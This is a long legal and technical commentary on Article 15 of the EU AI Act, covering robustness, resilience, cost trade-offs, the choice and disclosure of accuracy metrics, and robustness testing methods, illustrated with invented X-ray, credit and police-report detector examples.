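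Recital 75 also uses "technical robustness", although Article 15 has only "robustness". Nolte and colleagues suggest that the terms may be synonyms, with the adjective carried over from earlier documents, or that Article 15 may include a non-technical kind of robustness, which would explain why it mentions organisational measures. The terms are more likely to be synonyms, because Recital 75 itself calls for both technical and organisational measures. Either way, the provider needs both kinds of measures, such as a fallback mode in the software and staff who respond when a hospital reports strange results.

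The clash with the EU Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, is harder to dismiss. That law created a European system for certifying the security of digital products. As Nolte and colleagues explain, it defines cybersecurity as all activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other people from cyber threats. A cyber threat can be any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt such systems, which includes accidents, such as a burst pipe above a server room, as well as hacking.

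Nolte and colleagues argue that the AI Act artificially splits the concept of cybersecurity by moving unintended causes to robustness. They see a conflict with Article 42(2), under which authorities presume that a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. They take this as a sign that the Cybersecurity Act's wider definition also applies in the AI Act.

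That inference is open to doubt. The Cybersecurity Act defines its terms for its own purposes, and the AI Act does not adopt those definitions. Article 42(2) is also consistent with the narrower meaning, because a certificate may cover more than Article 15(5) requires, and the presumption of conformity would then not apply to the excess.

The difference could still matter to a provider, because if accidental failures counted as cybersecurity, a certificate that covers accidental data loss might prove compliance with part of Article 15(4). Relying on this would be unwise. The provider can use the certificate's test results as evidence of robustness, but it should expect an authority to examine them like any other evidence.

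The AI Act does not always separate accidents from attacks. Recital 115, on the cybersecurity of general-purpose models with systemic risk, mentions accidental model leakage alongside theft and cyberattacks. Nolte and colleagues list this leakage among adversarial threats, although it involves no adversary. Their division between accidents and attacks works well for Article 15, where the two paragraphs support it, but it should not be applied automatically to the rest of the Act.

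### How resilient is "as resilient as possible"?

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". On their face, these are different standards, because a level of robustness can be appropriate without being the highest possible.

Nolte and colleagues treat paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specification. On their reading, "appropriate" robustness means "as resilient as possible". This follows the usual rule that a specific provision takes precedence over a general one, and it gives both paragraphs a function.

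They also conclude that the Act is stricter on robustness than on cybersecurity, where paragraph 5 requires systems only to be "resilient". They suggest this is because errors and faults are primarily within the provider's control, while attacks are less so.

This second conclusion is less certain. The words "as possible" can strengthen a duty, but they can also limit it. Someone who promises to arrive as early as possible, rather than by nine, has an excuse if the train breaks down. The Commission's 2021 proposal used "resilient" without this qualifier for both robustness and cybersecurity, and the legislators added "as possible" to the robustness paragraph only during the negotiations. They may have wanted to demand more, or they may have accepted that no system survives every fault.

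The point about control is also only partly true, since a software vendor has no say in which X-ray machine a hospital buys. Paragraph 5 uses "resilient" without qualification, but its next sentence qualifies the word by requiring solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The two standards may differ little in practice.

However strict paragraph 4 is, it cannot require robustness regardless of what is sacrificed. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" to every image is perfectly resilient, because no new machine, dust or noise will ever change its answer, but it is useless. The limits have to come from other articles, and Nolte and colleagues point to three provisions.

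Article 8(1) ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. A technique from a single recent paper is probably not "generally acknowledged" yet, but a provider cannot rely on its own usual practice if the rest of the field does better. The standard also rises over time, so once a method for detecting unfamiliar images becomes routine, a new product without it will be hard to defend.

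Article 9(4) concerns the balance between measures that fulfil different requirements. Making a system more robust may make it less accurate, for example, though researchers disagree about this. Nolte and colleagues cite some studies in which making models more robust reduced their accuracy on ordinary test data, and others for the view that a model can be both robust and accurate. A provider that gives up some robustness for accuracy should therefore demonstrate the trade-off on its own system, rather than refer generally to the literature.

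Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain, but this residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act gives no figure for what is acceptable.

These provisions are in tension with the wording of paragraph 4, but they do not necessarily override it. If acceptable risk were the only test, "as possible" would mean nothing, because a provider could stop improving its system once the risk was acceptable, even if a cheap and effective improvement were available. But a test of technical possibility alone would require providers to keep improving their systems indefinitely, since it is always possible to add another backup.

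The best way to reconcile them is to treat acceptable risk as a minimum that every system must reach. Beyond that, the provider must still make the improvements that the state of the art allows, unless they would upset the balance with other requirements.

### When more robustness is expensive

It is unclear whether a provider may refuse to make an improvement because of its cost, since Article 15(4) does not mention cost. Article 50(2), on marking synthetic content, and Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, on the security of personal data, both list the costs of implementation among their limits. The legislators included cost in those provisions, so its absence from Article 15(4) may be deliberate. Article 9(5)(a) likewise requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", rather than as far as they can afford.

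There are also good arguments on the other side. Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, and "reasonably" leaves some room to consider cost. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law. A measure that hardly any company can afford is also unlikely to become the generally acknowledged state of the art.

A sensible middle position is that cost never excuses an unacceptable risk, but that it can justify leaving out an expensive improvement with little benefit. Some invented figures for the X-ray classifier show how this might work. Suppose it misses 5 in 100 cases of pneumonia on images from ordinary machines, but 15 in 100 on images from the portable machines that hospitals use at the bedside. The vendor considers these options:

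| Option | Extra cost | Missed cases per 100, portable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 15 |
| Detect portable images and leave them to the radiologist | €20,000 | The software gives no answer |
| Collect portable images and retrain the network | €400,000 | 7 |
| Retrain, and add a second network as a check | €1,200,000 | 6.8 |

If 15 missed cases in 100 is an unacceptable risk, the vendor must act, whatever the cost. It would also struggle to justify leaving out the detector, which is cheap and uses familiar technology.

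The detector makes the system more robust because the software no longer gives unreliable answers, even though the network itself reads portable images no better than before. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, then an overall assessment based on the results. They rely partly on the list of components in paragraph 5, which concerns attacks. Separate assessments help find weak points, but robustness should be judged by the result for the whole system, since paragraph 4 allows a backup to make up for a weak part.

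Whether the vendor can stop at the detector depends on the intended purpose. If portable machines produce 2% of a hospital's images, the vendor probably can. If they produce half, and the vendor advertises the product for emergency wards, a classifier that gives no result for half the images hardly serves its purpose. Retraining is an ordinary technique and would more than halve the number of missed cases, so the vendor would have trouble arguing that €400,000 is too much unless it could show that its price or market made the product unviable at that cost. Even then, an authority might answer that the vendor should not sell it for emergency wards.

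The second network would cost another €800,000 and catch one more case in every 500. It would also slow down each reading and might produce more false alarms. If the risk is already acceptable after retraining, the vendor has a strong case for leaving out the second network.

The vendor could also exclude portable machines from the intended purpose. This exclusion matters under Article 8(1), provided that the sales brochure does not show the software being used at the bedside. But busy staff may upload portable images anyway, which is foreseeable misuse, so the vendor would still need the detector.

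Article 15 has no exception based on size, so small companies have to reach the same level of robustness as large ones. The Act does make some formal duties easier for small companies, and the European Union extended some of this relief to somewhat larger firms in 2026.

Whatever the vendor decides, it should record which improvements it rejected, what each would have cost and achieved, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Article 9 already requires a documented risk management system. Without such a record, an authority that sees seven missed cases in 100 cannot tell whether the vendor decided carefully or never looked for anything better.

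### Guidelines still to come

The Commission is legally required to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The *Article 96* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives two wordings of this requirement, which differ over Article 26 but both include Article 15. According to MLex's *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*, the Commission's AI Office told member states that it planned separate guidance on classification and on the obligations. The draft guidance on classification came out in May 2026.

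Draft guidance on the obligations, the part that matters for Article 15, does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, had announced that work on guidance for the high-risk requirements would take place during 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November the Commission was instead seeking comments on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain deployers must carry out. Standards do not fill the gap yet. In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service counted only one published harmonised standard, which concerns quality management.

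Some related guidelines do have a deadline. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), lists guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3), which the Commission should publish by 1 August 2027 under Recital 37 of the amendment. They should explain to makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, how to fit the Act's requirements into existing risk and quality management. The X-ray vendor may learn from them how to avoid keeping two risk files, but probably not how many missed cases are acceptable.

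Nolte and colleagues want guidelines and standards to define how much robustness is required and which aspects the term covers. Providers of Annex III systems need this guidance first, because their duties begin in December 2027. Recital 40 of the amendment calls for supporting measures "in due time" but gives no date.

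## Choosing and declaring accuracy metrics

Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data. Nolte and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. The AI Act lets providers choose the metric but requires them to disclose the results and justify the choice.

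### What accuracy means in the Act

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of correct answers, like the 95% in the X-ray example. The Act doesn't define the word but seems to use it more broadly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) tells the European standards bodies to understand accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. It calls the share of correct answers "statistical accuracy" and treats it as one of several possible metrics.

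The request does not bind courts, but the wording of the Act supports it. Article 15(3) mentions both accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics". Nolte and colleagues conclude from this that accuracy is an objective that different metrics can measure. On this reading, accuracy differs little from "performance", which Article 3(18) defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

Translation can also make a metric's name ambiguous. The Spanish version of the Act uses *precisión* for accuracy, but Spanish-speaking engineers also use that word for precision, a different metric. AESIA's *Guía de precisión* (2025), non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, includes a note on the problem. A provider that sells in several countries should print the formula next to the name of each metric.

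### Four metrics and one credit model

Suppose 10,000 people apply for credit and 500 of them will default. A model flags the applicants it expects to default. There are four possible outcomes:

- true positives (TP): defaulters whom the model flags
- false positives (FP): reliable borrowers whom it flags, or false alarms
- false negatives (FN): defaulters whom it misses
- true negatives (TN): reliable borrowers whom it leaves alone

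The usual metrics combine these counts:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged applicants who default, and recall is the share of defaulters the model flags. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Model | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
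|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 500 | 9,500 | 95% | Undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Real model | 350 | 700 | 150 | 8,800 | 91.5% | 33% | 70% | 45% |
| Real model after a market change | 250 | 400 | 250 | 9,100 | 93.5% | 38% | 50% | 43% |

When one outcome is rare, a model that never predicts it can have the highest accuracy and still be useless. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well.

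The last row shows the problem for robustness. The market changes and different people start to default, though the number of defaulters is still 500. Accuracy and precision rise, and F1 hardly moves, but recall falls from 70% to 50%. A provider could report that its model performed well despite the change if it tracked accuracy, but would have to report a serious failure if it tracked recall.

Which of them is right depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing one defaulter is as bad as U false alarms, the total harm is U × FN + FP, which is 150U + 700 before the change and 250U + 400 after it. The two are equal when U is 3, so the model got worse if a missed defaulter is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and better if it is less. Accuracy gives both errors the same weight (U = 1), and by that measure the model that flags nobody scores better than the real one.

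No test can determine U, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call decisions like the choice of U "techno-normative" because they settle a question of values through a technical choice. They add that even assuming a valid U exists can be controversial, for example when U weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

In lending, the two errors also hurt different people. A missed defaulter mainly costs the lender money, though the borrower may end up with an unaffordable debt. A false alarm can deny credit to someone who would have repaid. The Act's high-risk requirements exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not lenders' profits. A provider should therefore also report the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of reliable applicants the model flags. It fell from 7.4% to 4.2% after the market change, so reliable applicants were better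 off.

### What the provider must disclose

The provider has to put accuracy figures in the instructions for use and in the technical documentation described in Annex IV. The instructions go to the deployer, in this case the lender. The technical documentation is for the authorities and any outside body that assesses the system.

In addition to the declaration under Article 15(3), Article 13(3)(b)(ii) requires the provider to state in the instructions the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it has tested and that the deployer can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. If the X-ray vendor knows that its classifier misses more cases on images from portable machines, it has to warn hospitals in the instructions. Under Recital 74, providers should present performance figures clearly and without "misleading statements".

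The technical documentation must go further and include:

- the test procedures, the test data, the metrics and all the test reports, dated and signed (point 2(g));
- the overall accuracy that the provider expects for the intended purpose, and the accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the system will be used (point 3);
- an explanation of why the metrics suit this particular system (point 4).

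Article 13 requires the instructions to include performance figures for groups as well, but only where appropriate. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives smaller companies relief that includes simpler documentation duties.

Figures for separate groups can reveal problems that the overall figures in the table above don't show. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 credit applicants are under 25, and 950 of these would repay. If 190 of the model's 700 false alarms are for these applicants, it wrongly flags 20% of applicants under 25 who would repay, compared with 6% of older ones.

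But figures for small groups are less certain. The recall of 70% rests on 500 defaulters, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 74%. If only 50 of the defaulters are under 25, the same recall in that group has an interval of about 57% to 83%. The provider should publish these ranges, because without them a lender could mistake a chance difference between groups for a real one. For smaller subgroups, such as young women from one ethnic minority, the provider needs either to collect much more data or to say that it cannot give a reliable figure.

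How the provider splits its data also affects the measured accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that when a dataset contains several images of the same patient, it can be better to put them all in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test may partly measure how well the model recognises patients from the training data.

### How accurate is accurate enough

The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so an obvious approach is to compare the system with the people who do the job now. The provider must then decide whether the system should match the average professional or the best one, and whether it has to outperform people on every metric.

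Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that how well a system must perform depends on its role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while software that only supports family doctors could perform less well and still be useful. This approach is sensible, but it works only if people use the system in the role the provider assumed. If doctors stop looking at moles that the software has cleared, for example, the software has in effect replaced them.

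### The Spanish guidance

AESIA tells providers to choose metrics based on the system's intended purpose and the risks they have identified through risk management. The annex to its guide lists metrics for different kinds of model, and the rest of the guide uses two invented systems as examples.

One of these ranks employees for promotion. Its provider chooses discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit for good candidates near the top of the list than for those further down. This suits the system's purpose because who ranks 80th matters little to a manager with three promotions to give. The metric would suit the CV-screening tool for the same reason.

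The other system looks for false reports to the authorities. Its provider picks the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen false report a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This choice is less convincing, because AESIA's own annex recommends the precision-recall curve over AUROC when one class is much rarer than the other, as false reports may well be. The main risk in the example is that the system treats a genuine report as false. AUROC also does not show how often that happens at the threshold the authorities use, although the four counts the provider adds would show it.

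The guide is more useful on documentation. It recommends a "model card" that explains why the provider chose each metric and decision threshold, how it calculated the values and how uncertain they are. AESIA also advises comparing the model with a trivial one that always predicts the most common outcome, but not relying on that comparison alone. This comparison would immediately show that the credit model's 95% figure is misleading.

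### Selective metrics and how to spot them

A provider can make a weak system look good by calculating many accuracy metrics and truthfully declaring only the one with the best result. Nolte and colleagues compare this to "fairness hacking", which means choosing whichever fairness metric makes a model look fair.

The provider can also choose test data that makes the model look better. Suppose it tests the credit model on 500 defaulters and only 500 reliable borrowers. The model still catches 350 defaulters but now raises only about 37 false alarms, so its precision rises from 33% to 90%. The model is the same, but the test included far fewer reliable borrowers than the real applicant pool does.

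The Act does not require providers to declare every metric. Its best protection against a misleading choice is the word "relevant" in Article 15(3), together with the duty to explain the choice of metrics. A provider would struggle to defend accuracy as the only relevant metric for a credit model, because a model that always predicts the most common outcome also scores well on it. F1 is easier to defend, but it would hide almost all of the fall in recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest reporting metrics separately, by analogy with the Act's rule on separate figures for groups. This is good advice, but the Act does not expressly require it.

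An auditor should start by asking for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, from which anyone can recalculate accuracy, precision, recall and F1. These counts must come from the same decision threshold that the product on sale uses, because a lower threshold catches more defaulters but also raises more false alarms. The auditor can then check whether the share of defaulters in the test data matches the share among the lender's customers.

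The dated test reports are the next thing to check. If the early reports track recall but the provider declares only accuracy in the instructions, the provider should have to explain the change. If the risk file lists wrongful refusals as the main danger and no metric counts them, the set of metrics is incomplete.

A checklist alone may not catch any of this. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks. Its list, which it says is not exhaustive, includes only calibration under "Accuracy & Uncertainty". Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If 5% of applicants default, a credit model that gives every applicant a 5% chance of default is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell any two applicants apart.

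### What happens when a metric becomes a target

Recall and precision are each easy to maximize alone. A model that flags all 10,000 applicants has 100% recall, and one that flags only a single, obvious defaulter has 100% precision.

Less extreme versions are more likely in practice. Suppose a contract requires 70% recall, and the market change has cut the model's recall to 50%. The provider can meet the target again by lowering the threshold, but this raises false alarms to 1,400, so the model flags twice as many reliable borrowers as it did originally.

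*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "specification overfitting" for cases in which a system improves on a specified metric at the expense of its main task or other requirements. The paper reviews 74 papers that measured an additional property, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the metric, but only 48 papers examined the effect on other metrics, and 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the results.

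Roth and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes, without saying so, that some metric can accurately measure every requirement and that changing a system to satisfy a metric will not harm its overall performance. This is too harsh on the Act. The balance that Article 9(4) requires already allows for such conflicts, and Annex IV requires providers to justify their metrics, which implies that not just any metric will do. The criticism would apply better to a harmonised standard with a fixed pass mark, because a provider that reached the mark would gain a presumption of conformity and have little reason to look further. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to focus on procedure and leave such value judgements to providers.

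A provider can reduce the danger by setting limits in advance for the metrics it is not trying to improve. The lender's contract could require 70% recall and cap the false positive rate at 8%. The provider would then have to improve the model, because moving the threshold would no longer be enough to meet both requirements.

### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. These would make it harder for providers to choose tests that make their systems look better than they are. Recital 74 refers to the EU's laws on measuring instruments, which aim to ensure accurate measurements and fair trade.

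Little seems to have come of this so far. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, has mainly published warnings about current benchmarks and studies of general-purpose models. *AI benchmarking* (2025) reviews the weaknesses of current benchmarks and, according to the Commission, draws on about 110 studies to give nine reasons for caution. In October 2025, the Centre released a collection of six external studies on general-purpose models, including Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). The collection does not address the accuracy of high-risk systems.

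The comparison with measuring instruments also has limits, because a classifier's accuracy depends on whose X-rays it reads, while a kilogram is the same in every shop. A shared test would help a hospital compare two products, but it would still need to know how well each works on its own patients. A public test set may also end up in the training data, which would inflate the scores.

For now, AESIA recommends the benchmarks that researchers in each field use most. Its examples are dated. They include MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the early language models BERT and GPT-1 to GPT-3. A provider would prove very little by comparing a new product only with GPT-3, and the guide says that benchmarks need updating as the field advances.

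### Accuracy of generated text

Accuracy is harder to measure when a system writes text. If the CV-screening tool also summarises each applicant's career, a summary can't be checked against a single right answer, because many different summaries could be correct.

AESIA lists several metrics for language models. One is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives the N words of a test text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

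perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity gives some indication of fluency but doesn't measure whether the output is true. The BLEU metric counts the short word sequences that the output shares with a reference text. If the reference is "the applicant has never managed a team" and the tool writes "the applicant has managed a team", the two sentences share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

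The Commission's broad definition of accuracy is more helpful here because it focuses on the task. A recruiter needs a summary that is true and leaves out nothing important, and a provider can adapt precision and recall to measure both. If a summary makes 10 statements and the CV supports 9 of them, its precision is 90%. If an expert lists 15 facts that a recruiter would need and the summary contains 9, its recall is 60%. Serious errors should count for more, since an invented medical degree matters more than a missing summer job.

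The provider needs people or another language model to judge whether the CV supports each statement, and it should say which it used and how often two judges agree. It should also run the tool several times on each CV, because a language model may produce a different summary each time.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the standards bodies are working on a technical report about accuracy in natural-language tasks. A general standard on accuracy is also planned, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists as prEN 18229-4. Until these appear, the provider could get the most convincing evidence by giving one group of recruiters the summaries and another the full CVs, then checking whether both groups invite the same applicants.

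## Testing robustness step by step

The accuracy figures in the instructions for use describe how a system performed under the conditions of one test. To test robustness, the provider changes those conditions and measures accuracy again. The AI Act does not prescribe a procedure for this, and the existing guidance leaves most decisions to the provider.

### Which performance, and against which changes

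ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international technical report on neural networks, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No system can do that, and no test could prove it, so *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits the idea in two. "Robustness of what" is the performance that must stay stable, such as the share of pneumonia cases the X-ray classifier finds. "Robustness to what" is the change it must withstand, such as a new X-ray machine.

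The use case, the data and the model determine which changes matter. In a hospital, the relevant differences are in scanners, patient size and radiation dose. The type of data determines the kind of disturbance, such as blur or noise in images and typos or unusual words in text. Some model design choices also create weak points. For example, batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

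The answers should produce a claim that testing could prove wrong, unlike "Our product is robust to changes in equipment". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) calls for such a claim to name the system or component, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark. The X-ray vendor could claim that version 3 of its product misses at most 8 in 100 cases of pneumonia on images from two named models of portable machine.

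Tamponi and colleagues illustrate their approach with two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. In one, researchers attacked a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, using six methods at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other X-rays from that hospital and on a collection from the United States. Both teams measured AUROC before and after changing the images, but their tests had almost nothing else in common.

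Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context call for very different tests. This goes a little too far, because the tests two research teams chose don't establish which tests two products would need. A company selling either network as a high-risk system would need both kinds of evidence, because laboratories prepare and scan tissue in different ways and somebody could tamper with a chest X-ray.

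The tuberculosis test also has a weakness that providers should avoid. The US collection also contains other lung abnormalities, so a lower score could be due to the patients, the machines or the mix of diseases. A draft standard on statistical testing by ISO/IEC (2025), two international standards bodies that work together, requires the main difference between two such datasets to be the one under test. Ideally, the X-ray vendor would compare images of the same patients from both machines. Taking extra X-rays just to test software would expose people to needless radiation, so the vendor would have to find patients who needed X-rays from both machines anyway.

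To help providers choose, Tamponi and colleagues want standards for individual fields, each with a list of likely disturbances. Such lists would stop two makers of X-ray software from testing against entirely different problems. The researchers also propose a public repository of test methods, which the standards bodies would maintain and providers could contribute to. But somebody would have to check the contributions, because providers have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass.

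### Six steps and a detector of false police reports

AESIA (2025) offers a complete procedure in its robustness guide, a companion to its accuracy guide. It has six steps:

1. Decide how robust the system needs to be, in which respects, and which metrics will show it.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods or a combination.
3. Run the experiments and record the results, the datasets and the system's outputs.
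4. Analyse the results against the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them across all the experiments, including how they have changed over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, go back to whichever step can correct the problem.

The last step needs more care than AESIA gives it. Most of the remedies it lists change the test rather than the system: new metrics, different experiments, another way of collecting data, a corrected analysis. A provider that keeps redesigning the test will eventually pass it. If an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The provider should therefore keep some data unused for the final test and report every attempt. In AESIA's promotion example, the provider stores all the experiments with the matching version of the model, which helps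 with this reporting.

AESIA also reuses its example of a detector of false police reports to show what an experiment looks like. In its risk analysis, the provider finds that certain keywords could cause the system to mark a genuine report as false, which is the main error to avoid. The provider selects equal numbers of genuine and false reports, then creates new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words (10 in a 200-word report), using a broad collection of Spanish vocabulary. It then compares the system's outputs for the original and altered reports.

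AESIA does not specify how many reports the provider needs, what counts as a failure or, most importantly, how many failures are too many. In the promotion example, the design team sets the thresholds, but the guide gives no values and no method for setting them.

The figures in this example are invented. The provider takes 300 genuine and 300 false reports that the detector classifies correctly, makes one altered version of each, and counts a failure whenever the label changes. Mistaking a genuine report for a false one and mistaking a false report for a genuine one are not equally serious, so the provider sets a separate failure limit for each group in advance.

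| Reports | Number tested | Labels that changed | Failure rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 300 | 9 | 3% | 2% |
| False | 300 | 3 | 1% | 5% |
| All | 600 | 12 | 2% | None |

The detector fails because it reclassifies too many genuine complaints as false. The detector would have passed if the provider had set a single limit of 2% for all reports.

Random word changes are also a crude imitation of the variation in real police reports, where people misspell words and use regional expressions, and officers abbreviate. A random change may even alter the facts. If "knife" becomes "bicycle", a different label might be right. Before seeing the detector's answers, someone should read the altered reports and remove those whose meaning has changed. Otherwise, it would be tempting to remove the reports the detector got wrong.

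The ISO/IEC draft has more realistic examples, such as swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typos. These tests are also easy to run, because the provider only has to check whether the output stays the same, without knowing the correct answer.

### How much change to tolerate

The ISO/IEC draft contains no numerical limits either, but it is stricter than AESIA about procedure. The provider must set and justify each limit before the assessment, taking into account the task, the use and existing good practice. The draft describes three quantities that a provider can limit:

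- the drop in performance between ordinary and changed data;
- the failure rate, meaning the share of individual tests that the system fails;
- the estimated probability that a robustness property does not hold, which is useful for rare failures.

The first two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment. Suppose the detector classifies 900 of 1,000 reports correctly. After the word changes, 40 of these become wrong, while 35 of the 100 it had misclassified become right. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.5%, but the label changes for 75 reports. For a decision about a person's complaint, the failure rate is more informative.

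A system can also perform poorly and still show only a small drop. Under the draft's rule, a classifier that is right on 70% of ordinary images and 70% of blurred images counts as robust to blur, because its performance does not drop. The provider should therefore set a minimum for performance on the changed data as well as a limit on the drop.

For the same reason, AESIA's annex of "metrics to establish robustness" can mislead. Most of the entries, such as the F1 score, are ordinary performance metrics, which are evidence of robustness only when the provider compares their values with and without the disturbance.

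A provider can choose a limit by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the police receive 20,000 genuine complaints a year and wording like that in the test is common. A failure rate of 1% would then wrongly mark up to 200 more complaints as false. If an officer rereads every marked complaint and corrects nine out of ten of these errors, the police would still dismiss up to 20 genuine complaints because of a few words. The provider can then ask whether this is an acceptable risk under Article 9, which is easier to discuss than whether 1% is a good score. The result depends heavily on the officer, so the provider needs evidence that officers do catch nine out of ten errors.

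Tamponi and colleagues recommend first measuring performance under normal conditions, then setting how far it may deviate from that baseline, with less tolerance where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. The ISO/IEC draft adds that the provider should test each disturbance separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. A dim X-ray might lower the classifier's accuracy by two percentage points and a tilted one also by two, while an image that is both dim and tilted might lower it by ten. Ten types of disturbance form 45 possible pairs, so the provider has to choose those that occur together in practice and explain its choice.

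A change in the mix of users can change a system's average accuracy even if the system treats each user as before. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women, but whose actual users are 80% men. If it understands 96% of words from men and 90% from women, its average is 93% in the test and 94.8% in use. With 80% women, the average would fall to 91.2%. The provider can predict such shifts from its figures for each group, without another experiment.

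### Empirical, statistical and formal methods

The ISO/IEC 24029 series divides test methods into three kinds. Part 1 gives an overview, part 2 covers formal methods, and the draft discussed here is part 3, on statistical methods. All three parts deal only with neural networks. The provider of a credit model built on decision trees can use the ideas, but the series does not cover that model.

**Empirical methods** rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. For example, the X-ray vendor could let radiologists use the classifier in a busy ward for a month and study what goes wrong. Such trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they seldom produce enough cases to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

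**Statistical methods**, such as the test with altered police reports, use many sampled inputs to estimate how often the system fails. They can also find concrete examples of failure, which help developers repair the system. They cannot rule out failures among the many inputs they did not sample. For example, if the provider replaces 10 words in a 200-word report with words from a vocabulary of 5,000, there are roughly 10^53 possible versions.

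**Formal methods** prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. The usual property is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if its output stays the same for every input x′ within a distance ε (epsilon) of x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

A simple credit model shows how a proof works. It calculates the score 2a − b + 0.5c from three facts about an applicant and approves the loan if the score is positive. One applicant scores 0.8. If each input could be off by up to 0.2, the score could change by at most 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7 and would remain positive, so no error of this size can change the decision. If each input could be off by up to 0.25, the score could fall by 0.875, and the worst combination of errors would lead to a refusal.

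Neural networks need many such calculations, because each layer passes a range of possible values to the next. Exact methods soon become too slow. Faster methods use simplified ranges that are wider than the real ones, so they sometimes fail to prove robustness that the network has. AESIA notes that the simplest ranges let a verifier handle millions of neurons per second but give imprecise results.

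Local robustness is also a limited guarantee, because it applies to one input at a time and the stable answer may be wrong. It also depends on how distance is measured. AESIA gives the example of a classifier that should still recognise a car in a photo after the photo is rotated by 5 degrees. The rotation changes many pixels, so a proof about small changes to each pixel may not cover it. The provider would have to define the range by the angle of rotation instead.

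**Global robustness** means that a property holds for all permitted inputs. AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness, as far as the state of the art and the risks require. For most classifiers, the local property cannot hold for every input, because wherever the answer switches from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", two nearly identical images get different labels. A limit on the output is a more realistic global property. AESIA mentions an insulin pump whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's limits, and a provider could try to prove this for every permitted sensor reading.

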